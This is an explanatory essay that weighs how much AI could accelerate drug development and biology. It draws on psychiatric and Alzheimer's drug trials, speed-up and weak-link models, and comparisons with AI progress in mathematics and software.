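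The first approved drug to work differently also began with an observation in patients. In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline as a memory drug in Alzheimer's disease and found that it reduced hallucinations and delusions. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to another messenger, acetylcholine. It also caused so much nausea and vomiting that Lilly dropped it. Karuna Therapeutics later paired it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks the same receptors in the body but barely enters the brain. In two five-week Phase 3 trials of about 250 patients each, the combination lowered PANSS scores by 8 to 10 points more than placebo. The FDA approved it in September 2024.

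Xanomeline mainly activates two muscarinic receptors, M1 and M4. Emraclidine was meant to improve on it by acting only on M4. In an early trial with 81 patients, one dose level lowered symptom scores by nearly 13 points more than placebo, and AbbVie bought the drug's owner, Cerevel, for about $8.7 billion. Two Phase 2 trials with more than 700 patients combined then failed in November 2024. In one, symptom scores improved by 16.5 points on that same dose and 13.5 on placebo. In the other, the placebo group improved more than the group on that dose.

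Emraclidine may have failed because it was too selective. Scannell told Lubroth that many psychiatric drugs are "magic shotguns" that act on many receptors at once. When he last looked, nobody could easily predict a drug's effect on people from which receptors it binds to. Clozapine, often the best drug for patients whom other antipsychotics don't help, binds to many receptors. But another drug that selectively activates M4, from Neurocrine, beat placebo at one dose in a Phase 2 trial in 2024. The large placebo response could also have hidden a real effect of emraclidine.

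If Scannell is right, an AI system that designs a very precise molecule for one protein could be solving the wrong problem in psychiatry. AI might instead look for useful combinations of receptors to target, since there are too many for people to test one by one. It would still need a good way to tell which combinations help, and the emraclidine trials suggest that even trials in patients can be badly misleading when they are small.

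### AI-derived brain drugs in trials

PsychoGenics and Sunovion found ulotaront without first choosing a target. They gave compounds to mice, filmed the mice, and used machine learning to find behaviour like that produced by known antipsychotics. In a Phase 2 trial of 245 people with schizophrenia, ulotaront lowered PANSS scores by 7.5 points more than placebo. Both Phase 3 trials failed in 2023, and in one the placebo group improved by 19 points.

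*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes DSP-1181, a drug that Exscientia and Sumitomo developed for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The companies dropped it after Phase 1 although it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Recursion's lead programme, REC-994, was for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Recursion stopped it in 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that its efficacy was limited.

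| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Analysed the behaviour of treated mice | Succeeded in Phase 2, failed two Phase 3 trials |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched a known compound to the disease | Limited efficacy, dropped |
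| Baricitinib | Alzheimer's disease | Ranked it highly among 80 approved drugs | Detected in spinal fluid, benefit not tested |
| Bumetanide | Alzheimer's disease | Matched it to gene activity in people with APOE4 | Phase 2 trial registered, no results |

The baricitinib trial is small but sensibly designed. Researchers first tested whether the arthritis drug reaches the spinal fluid and changes signs of inflammation, which is the kind of check semaglutide needed. Among seven people with Alzheimer's disease, doubling the dose roughly doubled the drug's concentration, but the main marker of inflammation barely changed.

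Computers have produced far more drug candidates than anyone could test. One review found 573 drugs proposed for reuse in Alzheimer's disease between 2012 and 2022. Li and Gozes searched until July 2026 and found no computer-nominated repurposed drug that had worked in a Phase 3 Alzheimer's trial. Few have been through one, so this result reflects the difficulty of reaching that stage more than how well AI chooses drugs.

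Health records can produce impressive but unreliable leads. An analysis of 7.23 million people's insurance claims linked sildenafil (Viagra) to a 69% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. Li and Gozes don't find a drug effect that large believable, since men who take Viagra may be healthier and more active than those who don't, and another study found no link. AI can adjust only for differences between people that the records contain.

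### Better tests and better models

Researchers now have more genetic evidence for choosing drug targets than they had when they chose amyloid. They have linked 75 regions of the genome, many of them involved in immunity or the handling of fats, to Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. *The Alzheimer's disease drug development landscape* found in 2021 that drug programmes still in the laboratory targeted such pathways more often than programmes already in trials did. Most drugs based on this evidence therefore still have to be tested for effectiveness in patients.

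Researchers can also turn a patient's skin or blood cells into neurons that carry the same genetic risks. These neurons are human, but they resemble a newborn's more than an old person's, and they spend weeks in a dish while the disease takes decades. Scannell's company, Etheros, is taking a different approach, developing compounds that protected neurons in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies across macaques, rats, mice and pigs. Scannell, who has a financial stake in being right, told Lubroth that each of those models is probably wrong about people, but for different reasons, so consistent results across them are better evidence than a dozen similar mouse studies would be.

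The clearest measured gain is in diagnosis. Doctors used to need a brain scan or a spinal tap to confirm amyloid in a living patient. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a blood test that compares levels of a form of tau and amyloid, for use in adults with symptoms. In the supporting study, 92% of positive results and 97% of negative results agreed with a scan or spinal fluid test, though some results were inconclusive. A larger share of positive results would be false among people without symptoms, because fewer of them have amyloid.

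Such tests could make recruitment much cheaper. Novo Nordisk screened 9,981 people to enrol 3,808 in the semaglutide trials, and a blood test could have ruled out many of the others before an expensive scan. But the trials would still have taken years, because the patients who enrolled would have declined by only about two points in two years.

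## How much faster research goes when only some steps speed up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In that time, he would expect researchers to prevent Alzheimer's disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan. Research would have to go about ten times as fast as it does now, and whether it can depends on how much of it AI can speed up.

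### The forecast and its conditions

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. By that he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He pictures it as a virtual biologist that plans experiments and directs robots and people to carry them out, rather than as a tool for analysing data.

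Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on insight than on money or luck. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. However, they spent some of those years on experiments to learn what the system does, so a lack of insight explains only part of the delay.

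Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. But some experiments take a minimum amount of time, and scientists have to repeat and revise them. He therefore doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea that it could produce a thousand years of progress in five to ten years if enough work runs in parallel.

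Amodei has since repeated the forecast, saying in a November 2026 video for investors that four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* notes that his 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. If it proves as useful as CRISPR, it will be an early example of what the essay describes. Anthropic has a financial interest in the forecast, since it now works with six organisations on new medicines and has started its own drug programmes, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

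### A formula for one project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into time that AI can shorten and time that biology fixes, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow:

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

They apply this to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a PhD. It consists of 24 months of cognitive work such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of fixed biological time.

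| Scenario | Cognitive work | Laboratory work | Fixed time | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | – |
| Both kinds of work 2× faster | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8× |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 3× |
| Cognitive work 100× and laboratory work 25× faster | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 10× |

The three fixed months take up 8% of the original project but 83% of the fastest version. Even an infinitely fast AI could make this project only 12 times as fast. If the researchers had to wait a year for mice to age, the limit would be three times as fast.

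The last row matches Amodei's tenfold forecast, but it depends on the factors of 100 and 25. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications and found that most were quite small or very large. They took the factor of 2 from the small ones, which included everyday gains in writing and coding. The large ones came from highly automated systems doing specific tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes each, while human editors say such articles take 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in 8 days, whereas a person would have needed about half a day for each.

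These large speedups are an unreliable guide to how much faster a whole project would go. The robot was fast partly because it handled 16 samples at once, which helps much less if a scientist has to see one result before planning the next experiment. Summarising a subject quickly also doesn't mean that an AI can work out what to study. Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves warn against confusing faster tasks with shorter projects.

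They also asked eight researchers who had led studies in leading journals. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for running experiments and for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the factors were too high for that step too. One explained that they had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another that they had to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention. About half found the factors plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers. The sample is very small, and the researchers answered before today's AI systems existed, but better AI would not have removed the three-month wait.

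The formula may also count too much time as compressible, because it treats ethics approval and publication as cognitive work. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Most of the 17 weeks is waiting, which faster reading can't shorten unless journals change how they work. Papers take an average of 199 days to go from preprint to publication. If that delay stayed fixed in the example, the fastest version would take 10 months instead of 3.6 months, and the speed-up would fall from 10 times to 3.6 times. The delay matters less to science as a whole than to the project, because other researchers can use the preprint before the paper is published.

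Blekhman uses the same arithmetic, which engineers call Amdahl's law, to argue that AI will barely speed up research for now. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, then doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The eight experts said that cognitive work had taken up 73% of their projects, but the figures differ mostly because the 73% includes data analysis, writing and publication. The experts agreed that reading the literature was one of the quicker tasks. Blekhman's example seems too pessimistic about current AI, which also analyses data and drafts papers. But Blekhman is right to count the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant, which Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out.

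### From a project to a drug

Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, including 8.3 years of clinical development, the median that Brown, Wobst and colleagues found. If AI made everything before human trials instant, the drug would still take 8.3 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Change | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery twice as fast | 10.2 | 1.2× |
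| Clinical development a fifth shorter | 10.3 | 1.2× |
| Instant discovery | 8.3 | 1.4× |
| Discovery ten times as fast and clinical development in one year | 1.4 | 9× |

Amodei's forecast requires conditions close to those in the table's last row. In his essay, he assumes a delay of about a year for a drug that works very well, citing the Covid-19 vaccines as precedent. Most diseases would require a longer delay, partly because they progress slowly and hospitals take a long time to recruit patients.

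MIT Technology Review goes further and calls it impossible to cure humanity's ills within a decade, because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This is a little too strong, because at the median pace a drug could enter trials as late as the summer of 2028 and still be approved within ten years of Amodei's November video, and the fastest drugs take much less time.

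But companies would have to be right almost the first time. They often don't discover that a target was wrong until Phase 2, perhaps four or five years after the first human trial. Because they must wait that long to learn from a failed drug, a decade has room for about two attempts in a row, and Amodei assumes that researchers will need "a few tries".

### When tasks can't replace each other

Economists usually ask how much research a given budget produces, not how long a project takes. Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. For example, good data analysis is useless to a laboratory with no samples. The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. It is zero if a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and higher the more easily tasks can replace each other.

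Jones mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5. If a and b are the productivity of two equal halves of the research tasks, then

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ a + ½ ÷ b)

In a simple model, output is 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b), where a and b are the productivity of each half of the research tasks. When both are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, output rises to only about 1.8. Even if AI makes the first half infinitely productive, output only doubles, because 0.5/a falls to zero but 0.5/b stays the same.

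The general formula is output = (½a^θ + ½b^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = 1 − 1/elasticity. When the elasticity is 1, output is the square root of a × b.

| Productivity of half the tasks | Output at elasticity 0.2 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.17× | 1.33× | 1.41× |
| 10× | 1.19× | 1.82× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 1.19× | 1.98× | 10× |
| Unlimited | 1.19× | 2× | Unlimited |

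These results assume that the laboratory keeps the same people and money on each task. In practice, if half of its tasks became free, it could spend the savings on the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the two halves had cost the same, the laboratory could double its spending on the second half and quadruple its output. Jones allows for this in his calculations. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and making all of them infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. If AI could improve only half of them, it would multiply the rate by 1.44. These are gains in research per dollar and may not shorten any single project, because extra money can pay for more technicians and mice but can't make a mouse age faster.

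In this model, the share of tasks that AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. If machines had unlimited skill at everything they do, research could progress up to 4 times as fast once AI took over a quarter of human research tasks, 9 times as fast at half, and 225 times as fast at 90%. A tenfold gain would require slightly more than half. The eight experts classed most of their time as cognitive work, which makes that share more plausible for laboratory research. Jones expects much smaller gains in drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the tasks.

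The elasticity of 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who found roughly this median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they studied how results vary with the people on a team, and AI may not affect research in the same way. Jones, an economist, also notes that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than before.

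Health has a further bottleneck, because people who survive one disease eventually die of another. To double the human lifespan, as Amodei hopes, researchers would have to make great progress against nearly every major disease of old age, including the hardest to study.

### Critics of the weak-link models

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in a paper on how weak links restrain growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their forecast that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that they assume an elasticity of 0.2, at which even perfect performance on half of all tasks adds just 19% to output. But in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, so the results depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones thinks AI could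 well speed up growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of weak links.

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, even though companies have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model's parameters are also based on data from the past 40 years or more, and AI may change them, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. These criticisms seem fair, though Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once robots can do the work people still do, and expects this to happen by about 2030.

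Better robots would remove some bottlenecks in biology, such as handling animals, but they would have to be very capable. In McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, recalls that his laboratory took six months to discover that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch this, a robot would have to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there. Even then, robots couldn't shorten the decades over which Alzheimer's disease develops.

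Coey's point about aiming innovation at bottlenecks applies better here, because some biological waiting times can be shortened. Scientists often need up to a week to copy a piece of DNA and put it into cells, partly because they grow the DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. McCarty notes that another bacterium, found in a salt marsh, divides every 9.4 minutes. Bacteria that grew twice as fast could save a day or two per experiment. But human cells divide only about once a day, and researchers who need them can't switch to another species.

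### More projects and better ones

A model of how long one project takes leaves out the option of running many more projects. If companies started ten times as many drug programmes this year, and each took 12 years with the usual chance of success, approvals would rise tenfold, but only after 12 years. The companies would also need ten times as much money and as many patients, so research productivity would stay the same. Productivity would fall if they crowded around the same targets. With the crowding exponent of three quarters from the first section, ten times the effort yields only 5.6 times the output.

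Parallel work also helps less when each discovery depends on the last. Suppose a century of progress includes a chain of 20 discoveries, each requiring a year of experiments and the result of the one before. The chain would take 20 years no matter how many copies of an AI worked on it. A chain of five would fit within Amodei's 5 to 10 years. Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, major discoveries are independent of each other, but he doesn't estimate how long the longest chains are.

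AI could shorten such chains by choosing better experiments, which Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out of their estimates. If the three fixed months in their example were three one-month experiments, and AI chose so well that one was enough, the fastest version of the project would take 1.6 months instead of 3.6, making it more than 20 times as fast as the original.

In drug development, better choices could produce more medicines even if trials got no shorter. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company wants to double the number of promising drugs that succeed in late-stage trials. Newsroom America reports that he thinks AI is already helping, but gradually.

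*To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026) considers what would happen if AI stopped improving much beyond its current kinds of ability. Some tasks might go 10 or 100 times as fast, but TsviBT expects only small gains in designing new kinds of experiment and in conceptual understanding. Most of the eight experts had similar doubts about experiment design and hypotheses. Amodei's argument relies heavily on these tasks because he expects most of the progress to come from a few brilliant new tools. If TsviBT is right, AI would speed up much of biology's ordinary work, but major new tools would arrive only a little more often. Claude's possible gene-editing discovery is some evidence against this view, though a single discovery can't show how often AI would make others.

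Simulation could speed up research more than any of these changes, because it would replace slow experiments. But the best virtual cells still add little to what a measurement from another cell line already shows. McCarty points out that biologists can't even reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli*. They would have to run a great many real experiments before they could trust a simulation to replace them, so any large gain in speed would probably come late.

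### The productivity paradox

Blekhman compares AI in science with computers in business. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. Blekhman expects the same delay in science, or a worse one, because funders, universities and journals change slowly. A grant decision within four weeks would save a project far more time than an AI that analyses its data ten times as fast.

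Blekhman argues that the paradox has returned, citing a study in which about 90% of firms said AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over the past three years. The study is a poor guide to what AI will do in laboratories, since it covers ordinary businesses and a period when AI was much less capable. The history of computers is also partly encouraging, because they did eventually raise productivity.

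AI may also help institutions reorganise in ways that early computers could not, for example by checking an ethics application for problems as soon as a scientist submits it. But a committee that meets once a month still has to decide to trust the check or meet more often. All eight experts consulted by Hebenstreit and colleagues expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new methods and results to limit progress, and six called it a major or crucial limit. If science took as long to adapt to AI as businesses took to adapt to computers, the delay alone could use up Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

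## Why AI has moved faster in mathematics and software

AI transformed mathematics research before institutions had time to adapt. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

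Only about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim), compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Drug development has seen no such jump. Better robots or rules could remove some of the possible causes of this difference, but not others.

### How a computer checked the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this function encodes the prime numbers, so mathematicians can use the hypothesis to determine how accurately they can estimate the number of primes below any given number.

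On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude after months of work. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

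In Lean, a mathematician states a theorem precisely and writes out every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, for example, a mathematician can write them as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If an AI writes 2mn instead, Lean rejects the step, no matter how confident or persuasive the AI is.

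*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers verified the Riemann proof within a day. A referee who covered 50 pages every working day would have needed 20 years to read the written version. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026) repeated the work on university computers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

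Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove.

### Failure is cheap in mathematics

Because Lean responds quickly, an AI can propose a proof, see where it fails, change it and try again without waiting for a person. *Eureka* (2026), which presents a public service that works this way, cites a study of an AI agent that solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop of attempts and Lean checks solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students, Eureka's system costs 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts.

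In examples from *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), an attempt typically cost around 50 cents. Proving one theorem took 30 rounds and $17, but only seven rounds and less than $5 once the system had a memory.

Open research problems cost more to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems $300 for each attempt at 68 open problems, which the researchers had chosen in advance as worth a paper in a good journal. About 3% of attempts succeeded, so a solution cost roughly $10,000 on average. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was $1,000 to $11,000, which is consistent with the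 Erdős figure.

Drug development has a similar success rate, with 6 or 7% of drugs entering human trials winning approval, but each failure costs far more. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, a company has spent about $40 million and several years on a drug by the time it fails in Phase 2. The same money would pay for more than 130,000 attempts at an Erdős problem.

Easy checks also help AI companies train their models. Companies increasingly do this by having models attempt problems and rewarding answers that a computer can verify. They can train a model this way on millions of proofs, but not on millions of clinical trials.

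People still have to decide what to prove. When an AI system called Aristotle first produced a proof of Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, the wording on the problem's website was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Lean can't settle what he meant. The website Left to Solve offers AI agents 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 of them have been stated in Lean so far.

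### Programmers write far more than they release

Programmers also have quick checks, but theirs are less complete. They write tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An AI can run the tests, read the errors and try again, much as it does with Lean. However, tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they can't show whether anyone wants the product.

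*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who began using AI with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
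|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four. The new apps may be mediocre, or users may be slow to find them, and the data don't show which.

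Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, since people still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. With that elasticity, unlimited productivity on half of all tasks would raise output by only 26% in Benjamin Jones's model. Counting releases may understate the gain, though, because a team that releases monthly can put more into each one. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

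*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per developer doubled within ten months, from 21 to 44. By the researchers' preferred estimate, AI itself raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Each reviewer's load doubled because the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes.

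The company responded by automating the reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This suggests that automated review may have been good enough, although some faults take more than a few months to show up.

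Software has bottlenecks too, but this company could remove one by changing its own rules, and developers could undo a change that turned out badly. A drug company can't decide to skip Phase 3, and doctors can't undo a drug's harm the way developers can revert code.

### Theorems and drugs are different units

Comparing 32 solved problems with a year's drug approvals can't show how much faster mathematics is moving than biology, because a theorem comes near the start of a long path to practical use, while an approved drug comes near the end. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. If biologists counted predicted protein structures, their field would appear to have sped up enormously. Programmers' output also looks very different depending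 on whether one counts lines of code or releases.

Mathematicians also get credit for whichever problems are solved. OpenAI could publish 372 results and set aside more than 3,500 problems that its model didn't solve, and 63 of the 68 problems in the Erdős test were still open at the end. But a person with Alzheimer's disease needs a solution to one particular problem, and gains little if AI solves an easier one.

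### Five fields compared

The differences in how researchers check their ideas are easier to interpret than a ratio of outputs.

| Field | Time and cost per check | Reliability of the check | Available data | Quality of simulation | Legal and ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Often under $1 per attempt; a day for the Riemann proof | Nearly perfect once the formal statement is right | Published proofs, plus new ones that AI writes and Lean accepts | Not needed | Almost none |
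| Software | Seconds to hours for tests, longer for human review | Good for the cases tested, poor on what users want | Vast amounts of public code | Developers can usually run the real program | Few for most products |
| Molecular biology | Hours to months; $100,000 or more for some protein structures | Good for cells in a dish, often poor for patients | Hundreds of millions of sequences and cells, most of the cells unaltered | Very good for protein shapes, poor for cells | Few for cells, more for animals |
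| Neuroscience | Six months to photograph a cubic millimetre of mouse brain | Good for wiring, poor for what the wiring does | Whole worm and fly brains, 0.2% of a mouse's | Simple fly reflexes and basic worm behaviour | Animal welfare rules, little access to living human brains |
| Clinical medicine | Years; about $33 million for an average Phase 3 trial | High in large trials, lower in small ones or with surrogates | Millions of health records, which often mislead about causes | Poor | Regulators and ethics committees must agree first |

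Mathematics has the advantage in every column, so the table alone can't show which difference matters most. Fields that are strong on one measure and weak on another are more useful for working that out.

### Is it complexity, checks, data or institutions?

The complexity of living things is probably not the main obstacle, because AI does not always do worst on problems with the most parts or possibilities. AI has moved faster in mathematics, where a proof can be as intricate as one that runs to 17 million lines. It also predicts protein shapes well despite the vast number of possibilities, while nobody can properly simulate a worm with 302 neurons.

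A narrower version of this explanation, that AI struggles when important parts of a system are undocumented, fits the evidence better. Mathematicians know all their axioms, but the worm's wiring map left out the proteins that drift between its neurons. Software offers some support too, since a study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. Old code tends to depend on things nobody wrote down, although the newer projects also used more modern languages, which may explain part of the difference.

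If slow and costly checks are the obstacle, AI should do well wherever checks are quick and reliable, including in biology. It did well at Ginkgo, where robots could directly measure how much protein each recipe made. The explanation also fits the search for security flaws in software, where a working attack proves the flaw is real. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of them.

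The same note contains the best evidence against this explanation. It found no clear acceleration in the chess program Stockfish or in commercial optimisation software, even though a computer can easily check any improvement to them. Easy checking evidently doesn't guarantee fast progress, though these programs may have little left to gain after years of tuning, and AI companies may keep some of their discoveries secret.

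Cheap checks aren't always necessary either. AlphaFold succeeded even though checking a protein structure is expensive, because it could learn from decades of earlier experiments. If those results count as checks, the availability of cheap checks fits more of the cases than any other explanation.

The third explanation, poor data, is hard to separate from the difficulty of checking results. Amodei says that biology's problems of data, physical speed and complexity are related. In mathematics, checking and data are very closely linked because every proof that the proof checker Lean accepts can become training data, whereas in biology each new piece of data needs an experiment. The data explanation correctly predicts that AI would do better on protein shapes than on cells, but good data don't always lead to fast results. Regeneron's obesity target, for example, still had no drug in human trials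 after five years.

Slow institutions can explain much of the delay between the laboratory and the patient, but little of the gap in speed between mathematics and laboratory biology. If they were the main cause, the same science should go much faster under different rules, and lightly regulated research should already be fast. Britain's RECOVERY trial supports the first prediction. Work on virtual cells and worm simulations counts against the second, because it has been slow even though no regulator is holding it back.

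AI companies may also have put more effort into mathematics and code. Hall notes that they use proofs to show off what their models can do. If this extra effort explains the faster progress, biology could catch up once it gets similar attention. But companies have good reason to prefer problems whose answers a computer can check, so the difference in effort is partly a result of how easily answers in each field can be checked.

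### Whether general methods will win in biology too

Optimists expect biological results to become much easier to check. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, an opinion piece in Semafor, Albergotti (2026) thinks biologists are now learning the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". The lesson is that general methods with enormous computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. New instruments can measure thousands of proteins in a person's blood, and AI can analyze the results and find patterns that nobody understands. Albergotti expects robots with dexterous hands to handle mice and slice tissue around the clock, and AI to plan each experiment from the results of the last.

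Albergotti writes that a new generation of drugs from brute-force analysis is about to reach the market, but doesn't name any. Drug companies also tried industrial trial and error with high-throughput screening, but those tests were poor at predicting which drugs would work in patients. Albergotti's version is more promising when it starts with measurements from people, as human genetics does. But general methods won at chess and Go, two of Sutton's examples, partly because a computer can immediately determine the winner. Robots would make biology experiments cheaper, but wouldn't provide such a clear measure of success.

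Better instruments might help with that. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, describes a white blood cell chasing bacteria. Biologists' best way to study it is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, which captures only one moment of a constantly changing process. No existing tool can measure many variables quickly without killing the cell. On this view, a thousand times more data of the present kind would still miss much of what the cell is doing.

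Costs in biology may also fall more slowly than they did in computing. Asimov Press's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* argues that strong patents and high profit margins give biology companies less reason to compete on price, and that many biological processes take hours or days regardless of the equipment. DNA sequencing is an exception, since for part of its history its price fell faster than that of computing.

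A discovery by Anthropic will be an early test of the optimists' view. About 950 of the company's AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found a set of enzymes that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The agents did most of this on their own, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). In late September, the company's experts still didn't know what the enzymes do. If AI and robots can speed up laboratory work as Lean has sped up proofs, biologists should find out what these enzymes do, and whether they are useful, in far less than the 25 years that CRISPR took.
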